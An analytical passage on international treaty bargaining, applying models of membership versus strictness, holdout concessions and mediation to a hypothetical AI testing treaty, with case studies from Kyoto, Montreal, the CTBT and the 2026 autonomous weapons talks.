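In this model, members of a weaker treaty do a smaller share of the joint optimum, but not necessarily less in absolute terms. Members of the six-country treaty exercise 3 units of restraint each, the same as members of the three-country treaty. That is half of the joint optimum, which has doubled because the treaty has twice as many members. At 35 percent, each member does more than under the strict treaty. The model does not support changing "shall" to "should" in Article 7, a different kind of concession that could leave every member doing only what it would have done anyway.

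Countries also stay in the model's treaties only because the remaining members would cut back if one left. If the others in the six-country treaty kept to 3 units each regardless, a member would lose 2 in benefits but save 4 in costs by leaving, so it would leave. A fixed duty like Article 7 does not loosen when a member leaves, so members would need another reason to stay, such as a benefit that only members receive.

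Governments might also look further ahead than the model allows. Harstad describes work by the economists Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra in which a country considers whether its exit would lead others to leave. A strict treaty of five can then survive, because if one member left, another would follow, and the first to leave would end up with 15.5 instead of the 17.5 it gets by staying. By the same reasoning, a strict treaty of eight can survive, and its total restraint would be 66, nearly twice that of the best modest treaty. This assumes that countries cannot rejoin after leaving. If governments think this way, the case for weaker terms is much less convincing.

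The ten countries are equal, but real countries are not. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, simulated twelve unequal owners of spacecraft that could pay one another to reduce space debris, and the best stable group achieved 46 percent of what full cooperation would. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, argued that the way to get past Underdal's law is to include fewer countries and choose the most important ones, which is possible only when some countries matter more than others.

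The model also assumes that benefits add up smoothly, so a unit of restraint is worth the same whoever exercises it. This assumption fits greenhouse gases better than it fits a danger that one careless developer could cause alone.

Finally, treaty members in the model always keep their promises. But Harstad thinks that getting countries to comply may well be harder than getting them to join, because a country that cheats benefits from the others' full effort until they notice. He calculates that if members would end the treaty for good after any breach, they can sustain the joint optimum as long as they value the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one. The less likely they are to notice a breach, the less restraint they may be able to sustain. The AI power wants the chair to soften the duty that would make compliance visible, but without inspectors she might have to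 weaken the rest of the treaty too.

### Different duties for different members

Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), argues that widening an agreement weakens it only if all members must adopt the same policy. He criticises a 1998 model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which members vote on a single policy. Suppose eleven states around a sea are numbered from the one that wants to pollute least to the one that wants to pollute most. If only states 1 to 5 join and the majority decides, they adopt the level that state 3 prefers. If all eleven join, they adopt the much dirtier level that state 6 prefers, so admitting the more reluctant states weakens the rule for everyone.

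Gilligan points out that States 1 and 2 could even pollute more than they did before the agreement and still comply with it. Real treaties often avoid this by setting separate targets, as the Kyoto Protocol did. He therefore models states bargaining over a separate level for each member, and the trade-off disappears. Adding a reluctant state no longer requires the others to do less, and a broader agreement can be deeper than a narrow one.

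He finds some support in history. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies, and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist. Nobody kept a country out for fear that it would hold the rest back. He accepts that a single policy is the right assumption in some cases, such as the EU's common currency.

Separate targets deal better with reluctance than with free riding. In Gilligan's model, if one invited state refuses, the proposal fails and bargaining starts again, so a state cannot decline and still benefit from what the others agree. In the ten-country model, a state can stay out and still benefit. That model has a trade-off between wide membership and a strong agreement even though all the countries want the same thing, so separate targets would not remove it.

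Under Gilligan's approach, Article 7 would have a schedule of duties, with full tests in the forty countries and shorter ones in the AI power. But the forty build few frontier models, so few models would face the full tests. Developers in those countries might also object to tougher tests than their largest competitor faces.

### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted the countries that had ratified each one by 2006 and accounted for how long it had been open. They argue that the different parts of depth might affect membership differently, so they recorded separately whether each text contained certain features.

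| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more (could be chance) |
| Enforcement | 6% more (could be chance) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Financial or technical assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

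Only the results for targets and secretariats fit the idea that deeper treaties attract fewer members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more countries. This sounds encouraging for the chair, since Article 7 is largely about monitoring.

The measure is crude, though, because it records only whether each feature is present. A duty to send in an annual report could count the same as a visit from inspectors. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses are little more than nominal. If so, governments would have had no reason to avoid them. We can learn little from the ratifications without knowing how much the agreements required of governments.

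The sample also leaves out every negotiation that failed. Negotiators who feared that a strict text would drive countries away may have softened it before ratification. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully correct for this and that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. Their result for targets is not very firm either, since in an earlier draft under the same title they found an effect too weak to distinguish from chance. The 648 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect of assistance, because negotiators are most likely to offer it in treaties that need developing countries anyway.

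A count of ratifications also gives every country the same weight. Somewhat reassuringly, Bernauer and colleagues' main findings held up when they looked separately at groups of countries by population, income and type of government. But the chair needs to know about one government, and averages across many countries are little help with that. The researchers' model predicts 64 ratifications based on the Kyoto Protocol's features, but their data include 109, and the United States is not among them.

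### The dilemma for AI institutions

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied the dilemma to a central institution for governing AI. They think it is especially hard for such a body, because its main attraction would be strong rules with a membership that is not fragmented. It would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth", they write, or weaken its rules to gain members. Some of the leading AI states may be among the most opposed to global rules, and had already resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare.

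They cite the 2015 Paris climate agreement as an example of a trade in the other direction. Negotiators expected trouble in the US Senate, so they chose a system of national pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without a Senate vote. This weakened the demands on every member, and American membership proved temporary. It is less clear that the concession was a mistake, since a stricter treaty without the United States might have achieved even less.

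Cihon and colleagues suggest that a "critical mass" approach might avoid this problem. Negotiators would write several narrower treaties instead of one comprehensive agreement, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. For autonomous weapons, separate treaties might cover testing standards, liability and limits on use. Dario Amodei's proposal for narrow agreements is similar.

The chair could use this approach by moving Article 7 into a separate treaty. The AI power could then join the main treaty while the forty accepted inspections among themselves. This is still a trade by the earlier test, because it works like an opt-in and the AI power might never accept the separate treaty. That treaty would at least preserve a strict text that other governments could join later.

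A small membership does not guarantee strong terms either. WAICO and Pax Silica are small groups, yet neither seems to require much of its members. A small group can agree on strict rules more easily than a large one, but only if its members want them.

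## Which holdouts are worth a concession

Softening Article 7 might bring the AI power in, but the forty governments could still end up with a worse treaty than they would have had without that power. To decide, the chair has to compare two treaties that don't exist yet and guess the smallest concession the AI power would accept.

### Two conditions for a concession

Let *s* stand for the strictness of the rule, from 0 (members carry on as before) to 1 (full outside testing of every frontier model). The AI power's participation constraint is then

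*I*(*s*) + *p* ≥ *O*

where *I*(*s*) is what it gains from membership under a rule of that strictness, *p* is the value of any side payment, and *O* is what it gains by staying out. The chair can lower *s*, raise *p*, or find some way to make staying out less attractive.

The forty need a test of their own. If *V* is how much a treaty achieves, they should accept the weaker rule only if

*V*(weaker rule, holdout inside) > *V*(stronger rule, holdout outside)

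In the last week of talks, negotiators can easily compare the softened treaty with the wrong alternative. It will look bad beside a strict treaty that everybody signs and good beside no treaty at all, but often neither of those is the real alternative.

As a rough example, *V* could be the rule's strictness multiplied by the percentage of the world's AI capability that it covers. In this example, the members hold half of that capability and the holdout holds the other half.

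| Treaty | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rule, holdout outside | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
| Weaker rule for everyone, holdout inside | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Break-even rule for everyone, holdout inside | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Strong rule for the members, weaker rule for the holdout alone | 0.8 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 | 65 |

Weakening the rule to 0.5 is worth it here. If the holdout insists on anything below 0.4, the members should let it stay out.

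The break-even point depends heavily on the holdout's share of computing power. If every other country would accept a rule of 0.8, they could lower it to 0.2 to bring in the United States, which has 75 percent of computing power on the UN panel's estimate, but only to 0.68 to bring in China, which has 15 percent. For a country with 1 percent, the limit is about 0.79, so that country should get almost no concession.

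These figures assume that a rule half as strict does half as much good, which may be badly wrong for AI. If tests weaker than 0.6 miss the dangers they are meant to find, a treaty at 0.5 achieves nothing, however many countries join. If a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, a strict rule that leaves out half the world's capability should perhaps score much less than 40. The chair needs to judge which case is closer to the truth before she relies on the arithmetic.

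The example also assumes that the holdout joins. If the members weaken the rule to 0.5 and the holdout stays out anyway, the score is 25, so the concession is worth making only if the chance of the holdout joining is above 60 percent. She could avoid this risk by drafting the softer wording to take effect only once the AI power has ratified.

### Why others ask for the same exception

An exception for the holdout alone has two drawbacks despite its attractive score of 65. The other members' developers would complain about the competition, and their delegates would have seen that threatening to stay out works.

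If members with half of the remaining capability get the same exception, the score falls to 57.5. If all of them do, it falls to 50, the same as weakening the rule for everyone from the start. That is still better than 40, so the deal can be worth making even if the exception spreads. But members who see that asking works may keep asking, and the common rule could end up below 0.4.

### How a holdout sets its price

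The least a holdout will accept depends on how well it expects to do outside the treaty, and it has good reason to exaggerate this. Suppose the AI power would accept any rule up to a strictness of 0.6, while the forty would go down to 0.4. Both sides would prefer any rule between those limits to failure. The AI power would like 0.4, so it will probably say that it cannot accept anything stricter.

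Domestic politics can make this claim believable. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with other governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the agreements that could win approval at home. If the AI power's legislature would ratify nothing stricter than 0.5, the possible deals shrink to the range from 0.4 to 0.5, and the result will be closer to what the AI power wants. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

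A veto at home can also be too restrictive. If the legislature would accept nothing stricter than 0.35, no rule satisfies both sides and the talks fail.

Putnam's reasoning suggests that the American government would find it easier than the Chinese government to say that its legislature won't accept a concession, because an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly make that excuse. He also expects fairly self-sufficient countries such as the United States to drive harder bargains, since most of their citizens lose little if talks fail.

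A holdout's plea of domestic opposition may be a bluff. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, other governments pressed the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to stimulate the economy. He acted reluctant to the end, although he privately favoured the policy and needed foreign pressure to get it past opponents at home. Only his closest advisers suspected this. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, so a chair shouldn't be too confident that she can spot a bluff.

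Even if the veto is real, a concession may still fail, because a leader can sign in good faith and then be unable to win ratification. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. A hostile legislature justifies a larger concession but also makes it less likely to work. So a holdout needs to persuade the others that this deal will pass and that a slightly tougher one will not. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, as part of an effort to show that freeing American oil prices at once was impossible but that doing so by 1981 was feasible. The chair could ask the AI power for something similar, perhaps a private meeting with the legislators whose votes it says it cannot get.

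Those legislators also determine which side payments are worth making. Putnam argues that a payment's value depends on how much it improves the odds of ratification. Tariff relief for exporters who already support the treaty may not change any votes, but a much smaller benefit for an undecided senator's state might change one. The Carter White House offered public works projects to win over senators who were wavering on the Panama Canal treaties.

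A divided legislature can be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose 45 percent of its members would accept only inspectors from a UN body, 45 percent would accept only inspectors from allied countries, and 10 percent would accept either rather than have no treaty. Either version of Article 7 would pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent accepted only allied inspectors, the chair could offer only that version.

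### Changing the issues or the parties

The chair can also add or remove issues and parties. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examines how doing so can create or eliminate a range of possible deals.

The Bonn summit shows what adding issues can do. West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national income, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Putnam thinks neither government would have changed course as much without the summit. The two governments kept almost all of their promises. Similarly, if the AI power would accept a rule no stricter than 0.3 and the forty want at least 0.4, talks about inspections alone will fail. If the deal also included a secure supply of chip-making materials, the AI power might accept 0.5.

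Adding too many parties and issues can slow a negotiation. *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), a blog post, quotes Sebenius's later analysis of the UN talks on the law of the sea. He thought that nearly universal participation, a preference for consensus, a comprehensive agenda and the aim of a single package deal had "virtually guaranteed" that the talks would be long. They lasted nine years, from 1973 to 1982, which would be a very long time in AI, and the United States voted against the result.

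Bringing in another party can reduce the concessions a holdout demands. Each of the two leading AI powers would probably accept a stricter rule if the other joined too, because its main rival would also be restrained. Losing a party can strengthen the remaining holdouts' bargaining position, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

### Paying the leader of a race

A state that expects to win the AI race has an unusually attractive outside option. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models this case, with two rival powers considering a treaty that relies on a proposed technology. A secure processor attached to an AI chip could prove to other countries how someone had used the chip, or block forbidden uses.

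Each power gets a payoff of 1 from the treaty. Without a treaty they race, and the winner gets *W*. The loser gets nothing, and if the race ends in catastrophe, neither side gets anything. If *d* is the chance of catastrophe and *q* is a power's chance of winning otherwise, its expected payoff from racing is

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q*

For example, Aarne and Petrie set *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent. With these values, a power prefers the treaty if its chance of winning is below about 74 percent.

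A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, more than the 1 it would get from the treaty, so it would stay out. The laggard, with a 20 percent chance, would get 0.27 from racing. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader. If it could transfer value without loss, giving up 0.1 would leave the leader with 1.1 and itself with 0.9, and both would prefer the treaty. The laggard would still gain from the treaty if it gave up any amount less than 0.73.

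The concession a leader requires also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, it would join without a concession, even with an 80 percent chance of winning. A laggard might therefore give up less by convincing the leader of the danger than by offering it a concession. A leader with only a 60 percent chance of winning would get a payoff of 0.81 from racing and should join without a concession, so a laggard that waits until the gap has grown may have to offer one it could have avoided.

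The kind of concession the laggard makes matters as much as its size. The same formula gives the payoff from joining and then secretly cheating if *q* is the cheater's chance of winning. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, *q* stays near 50 percent and the payoff is about 0.68, less than the treaty's 1. If softer inspections raised *q* to 80 percent, the payoff would be 1.08. A weaker Article 7 could therefore bring the leader in but also give both powers a reason to cheat. Market access, chips or extra votes on the governing body would be safer concessions.

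These payoffs are illustrative. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the concession the leader requires would rise from 0.08 to 0.44, and the laggard would gain much less from the deal. In the model, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to AI. That preference would make racing more attractive and raise the required concession again.

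### Kyoto's threshold

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a treaty's own rules can give a holdout leverage. According to the United Nations treaty record, it could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

| Country or group | Share of 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
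| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| Others | about 8% |

When the United States rejected the protocol in March 2001, 63.9 percent was left. Losing Russia as well would have reduced the total to 46.5 percent, so Russia had a veto. Losing Japan instead would have left 55.4 percent, barely enough even if every other country ratified. But Australia looked likely to follow the United States, and losing both Australia and Japan would have left 53.3 percent, so in practice Japan had a veto too.

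Japan and Russia, often together with Canada and Australia, used their position to win concessions at Bonn in July 2001 and at Marrakesh that autumn (Dessai, 2001, *The climate regime from The Hague to Marrakech*). At Bonn, the other governments let countries count carbon absorbed by managed forests towards their targets, up to a yearly limit of 12 million tonnes for Canada, 13 million for Japan and 17 million for Russia. At Japan's insistence, they also put off making the penalties for missing a target legally binding.

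The next day, Russia held up the talks because it wanted its forest allowance doubled. edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks* warned that giving way could encourage other countries to go back on what they had agreed at Bonn. At Marrakesh, the conference president drafted an offer of 25 million tonnes, but Russia got 33 million. It also got easier reporting rules for forests. Under the stricter rules, it might not have been able to sell its spare emission permits. The others didn't get larger forest allowances, but they pressed for looser rules elsewhere. IISD's report on the Marrakesh talks, *UNFCCC COP 7* (2001), called the market for a ratifiable protocol "very much a buyers market".

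The concessions seem to have removed about half of the emissions cuts that the protocol could still have achieved after the American withdrawal. Dessai cites an estimate that the original protocol would have cut emissions by 755 million tonnes of carbon and that the withdrawal removed 520 million, leaving 235 million. The Bonn deal reduced the figure to 130 million. Den Elzen and de Moor (2001), in *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords*, calculated that Russia's extra allowance brought it down to 115 million. These figures may overstate the loss a little, because they leave out the carbon that forests really do absorb. With forests included, den Elzen and de Moor put emissions about 4 percent below the base year instead of half a percent.

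By the coalition's test, the governments were right to make the concession, because the alternative was a protocol that never took effect, and 115 is more than nothing. But they faced that alternative because of a threshold that negotiators had chosen in 1997. With a threshold of 40 percent, the others could have gone ahead without Russia.

The other members might even have cut emissions more without Russia. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, and its industry had shrunk so much since then that it could meet the target without trying. Other countries could buy its spare permits instead of cutting their own emissions. In den Elzen and de Moor's model, developed countries other than the United States cut emissions by 2.7 percent compared with what they would otherwise have been. If Russia and its neighbours had kept their spare permits for later, the cut would have been over 8 percent.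 Russia was pivotal because of the ratification rule, and its own emissions gave the others little reason to want it as a member.

A threshold is useful, though, because it assures each government that it won't be bound until enough of its competitors are. Japan might have been even more reluctant without that assurance.

Russia took three years after Marrakesh to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that he would speed up ratification. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes how Russia delivered its ratification that November, which allowed the protocol to take effect in February 2005. Australia had won a target that let its emissions rise by 8 percent, but it didn't ratify until late 2007.

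### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter condition. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to the text, partly because of this condition, and blocked consensus in the Geneva disarmament talks. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

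The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty in 1999, when approval required a two-thirds majority in favor.

With so many vetoes, a concession to any one state is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it achieves nothing legally unless all the others ratify too. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 64 percent.

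The negotiators adopted the rule because a test ban without the countries most likely to test would have achieved little, and no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while its rivals stayed free to continue. The treaty has done some good without entering into force. Its monitoring network operates, and North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But negotiators could have made the 44 ratifications a goal and let the treaty take effect sooner among states willing to be bound.

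The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this problem because it needs only five ratifications and doesn't require any particular state to ratify. A chair who expects a particular AI power to hold out could follow that example. If she worries that early members will be at a disadvantage, she could delay the most burdensome duties until a rival joins and let the rest of the treaty take effect at once.

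### How the Montreal Protocol won over developing countries

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by restricting chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Like a treaty with an emissions threshold, it could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. The threshold caused little trouble because the United States, one of the largest consumers, was among the treaty's strongest supporters.

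Bringing in developing countries was harder. They used few CFCs, but their use was growing fast, and China and India could eventually have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. The protocol and its 1990 amendments changed each part of their participation constraint.

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay the controls by ten years. In 1990, richer members set up a fund to help pay for the change to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and they promised another $80 million if China and India joined. The protocol also made staying out less attractive, because members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it and later had to stop exporting to them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified.

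Meanwhile, the controls became stricter. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 amendments required them to stop by 2000, and two years later the parties changed the deadline to 1996.

The ten-year delay was an exception, but unlike the Russian forest allowance, it depended on a measurable condition, so a rich country couldn't claim it by threatening to leave. It also had an end date, which the forest allowance lacked. In the earlier example, a treaty with a permanent exception for the holdout scores 65. If the exception ends after ten years and the holdout stays, the score rises to 80, which is what the members originally wanted.

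Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs, which made the later controls much easier to accept. It is hard to know how much the fund and the trade limits would have achieved without those substitutes. Nobody has an equivalent substitute for frontier AI.

The trade limits are the hardest part to copy in Article 7. They worked because most producers and the largest markets were inside the treaty, so an outsider had more to lose from exclusion than the members did. A coalition that included the United States could put similar pressure on a country that needs American chips or models. If the United States is the holdout, the forty would be threatening to cut themselves off from their main supplier.

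## What mediators do to reach a deal

To judge whether a concession to the AI power is worth making, the chair needs to know what each side would really accept. Neither side wants to reveal this to the other, but each may tell her in private. This knowledge is much of what a mediator contributes to a deal that the parties could in principle reach alone.

In the earlier example, the AI power would accept a strictness of up to 0.6 and the forty would go as low as 0.4. But if it publicly insists on 0.3 and they insist on 0.7, the talks will fail. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that governments accept strong chairs largely to avoid such failures. A chair who meets with each party separately can discover that a deal is possible and propose one.

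The same knowledge lets the mediator choose between deals. Only she knows that rules of 0.42 and 0.58 would both pass. Tallberg studied the European Union, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences, and found that chairs sometimes steer towards the outcomes they prefer. The parties can guess this, so they may not be frank with her either. If the AI power expects her to propose the midpoint, it can claim a limit of 0.5 when its real limit is 0.6, which moves the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.45.

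A chair also controls the draft and the timetable, so she decides which paragraph the delegates discuss first and when to break for private talks. She can propose terms that no party could safely propose itself. If the forty suggested 0.5, the AI power would treat it as their new opening position and ask for 0.4. Both sides can accept the same number from the chair without having offered it themselves.

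### One text that nobody has to defend

Chairs often put these advantages together in a single negotiating text. Fisher and Ury describe the method in *Getting to Yes*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The chair asks each party what it needs and why, without asking for concessions.
2. She writes a draft that no party has sponsored.
3. She asks each party what is wrong with the draft, but doesn't ask anyone to accept it.
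4. She revises it and asks again, as often as time allows.
5. When she can't improve it any further, she presents the whole text for a yes or a no.

At Camp David in 1978, the American mediators wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days before President Carter recommended one to Egypt and Israel. Each leader then had only to decide whether to accept it, and both did.

The method can weaken a principle because a chair who asks for criticism hears most from the parties that like the draft least. Under a consensus rule she has to satisfy them, while the draft's supporters will probably accept a slightly weaker version. After enough rounds, the text can lose much of its content without any party making a large concession.

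### Why a biased mediator may be easier to believe

The chair may have to tell the forty that the AI power isn't bluffing. Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a neutral mediator is badly placed to deliver this kind of news. The forty would have more reason to believe a mediator who was on their side.

Kydd's model covers disputes that could end in war, but a simplified version fits treaty talks. The mediator learns whether the AI power would accept 0.6 or only 0.4, then advises the forty either to hold out for 0.6 or to settle for 0.4. Settling always produces a deal. Holding out against a flexible AI power works nine times in ten and otherwise ends in the talks collapsing, while holding out against an inflexible one always fails.

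A neutral mediator who only wants a deal will always advise settling, because a certain deal is better than a 90 percent chance of one. The forty can work this out, so they learn nothing from her advice. A mediator who wants strict rules as much as they do, and values a deal at its strictness, will give advice that depends on the AI power. If it is flexible, holding out gives a 90 percent chance of a deal with strictness 0.6, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to him. Settling is worth 0.4, so he advises holding out. If the AI power is inflexible, holding out is worth nothing and he advises settling. Because he wants the same thing they do, the forty can believe him even when he advises settling.

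He loses this advantage if he badly wants a deal for its own sake. Suppose any agreement is worth an extra 2 to him because it would make his country look good. Holding out against a flexible AI power is then worth 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34, but settling is worth 2.4. He will therefore advise settling no matter what he has learned, just as the neutral mediator does.

One objection is that the model takes the mediator's knowledge for granted. Governments seldom confide in their opponents' friends, so a biased mediator may be easier to believe but have less to report. Bias also seems to help with only some problems. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that unbiased mediators do better when the parties doubt each other's good faith.

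### Three years with a rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, used most of these methods. His expert group dealt with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could block its report.

In 2024 he merged governments' proposals into what he called a rolling text, which he revised until September 2026. He describes the process in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Agreed passages remained provisional. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government that concedes something early can therefore take it back if it gets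 nothing in return, but any government can also reopen settled passages in the final week.

In den Bosch tried to prevent this by controlling what delegates discussed. By January 2026 he was urging them not to suggest new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In August he circulated "additional suggestions" alongside the official draft, so that governments could react to possible compromises that no one had formally proposed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that when he opened the last session on 31 August, he allowed no general statements, limited each right of reply to two minutes and reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours.

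On the final evening, he read out the group's understanding that a system would count as an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Turkey then stated for the record that "must" in the text only restated duties that states already had. The United Nations transcript of that evening shows that In den Bosch promised to include the statement and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that allows a meeting to run past its deadline. The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, but actually did so in the early hours of the 5th.

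The report contained the definition, a requirement of human judgment and control, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable and reliable, after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" and said the concessions were not a loss.

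The report was not binding, so the deletions did not allow armies to do anything new. But supporters of a treaty would now have to get those passages restored against the same opposition. They still thought the text was a good enough starting point. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

### The night of 20 November

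Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, presided over the convention's review conference in November, where governments had to decide what to do with the report. His government was not neutral. It had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a legally binding instrument and that more discussions of the same kind would not be enough.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a treaty attached to the convention. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, it would have banned some autonomous weapons and restricted others. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, states that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South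 Korea and Turkey also preferred a nonbinding agreement. China supported a new protocol or was willing to consider one.

The Russian delegation objected to the agenda on the first morning. It wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in a single session at the end of the week, and Thöni soon had to suspend the opening meeting. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately using up time, while the Americans were looking for words that everyone could accept. If the diplomats were right, better drafting could satisfy the Americans but not the Russians.

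By Friday, the draft asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the six o'clock deadline approached. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". He may have meant to appeal to the Russians, but he also showed them that Brazil, one of the seven, would probably settle for less.

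Thöni announced a compromise at about half past four in the morning. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports the American proposal and the final terms.

| | The seven states | United States | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Discuss guidelines | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | Binding | Nonbinding | Left open |
| Time | One year | Five years | Two years |

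The Swiss foreign ministry credited Peru with helping to broker the compromise, according to Al Bayan. This fits Kydd's argument quite well. Peru was one of 40 countries that Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed as calling for new law on these weapons, so other supporters of a treaty had reason to believe Peru's diplomats if they said that nothing stronger would pass. Another, simpler explanation is that Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject.

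### What the word cost

Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the replacement was "develop", which is probably another translation of "elaborate".

The previous review conference, in 2021, had already used the word "elaborate". Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main opponents of treaty negotiations there, and the conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 governments asked the group to "formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The 2026 mandate is to elaborate the instrument itself, which is much more definite than the "possible measures" of 2021.

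"Negotiate" would not have guaranteed a treaty, because under the consensus rule Russia could have negotiated for a year and then blocked the protocol. But the seven did lose an agreed answer on whether the result should be binding. The expert group will now recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports, and Al Bayan adds that the decision comes only after the drafting. Since the group works by consensus, any government that prefers guidelines can hold out for them then. "Elaborate" is therefore a trade under the test for ambiguous phrases, because the governments that wanted the weaker meaning can veto the stronger one.

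News organisations also disagreed about what had happened. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, while Paraguay's ABC Color reported that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations (*CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She stressed that one was still possible, but was less happy that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well states were applying the existing convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N.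 talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another forum, according to the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

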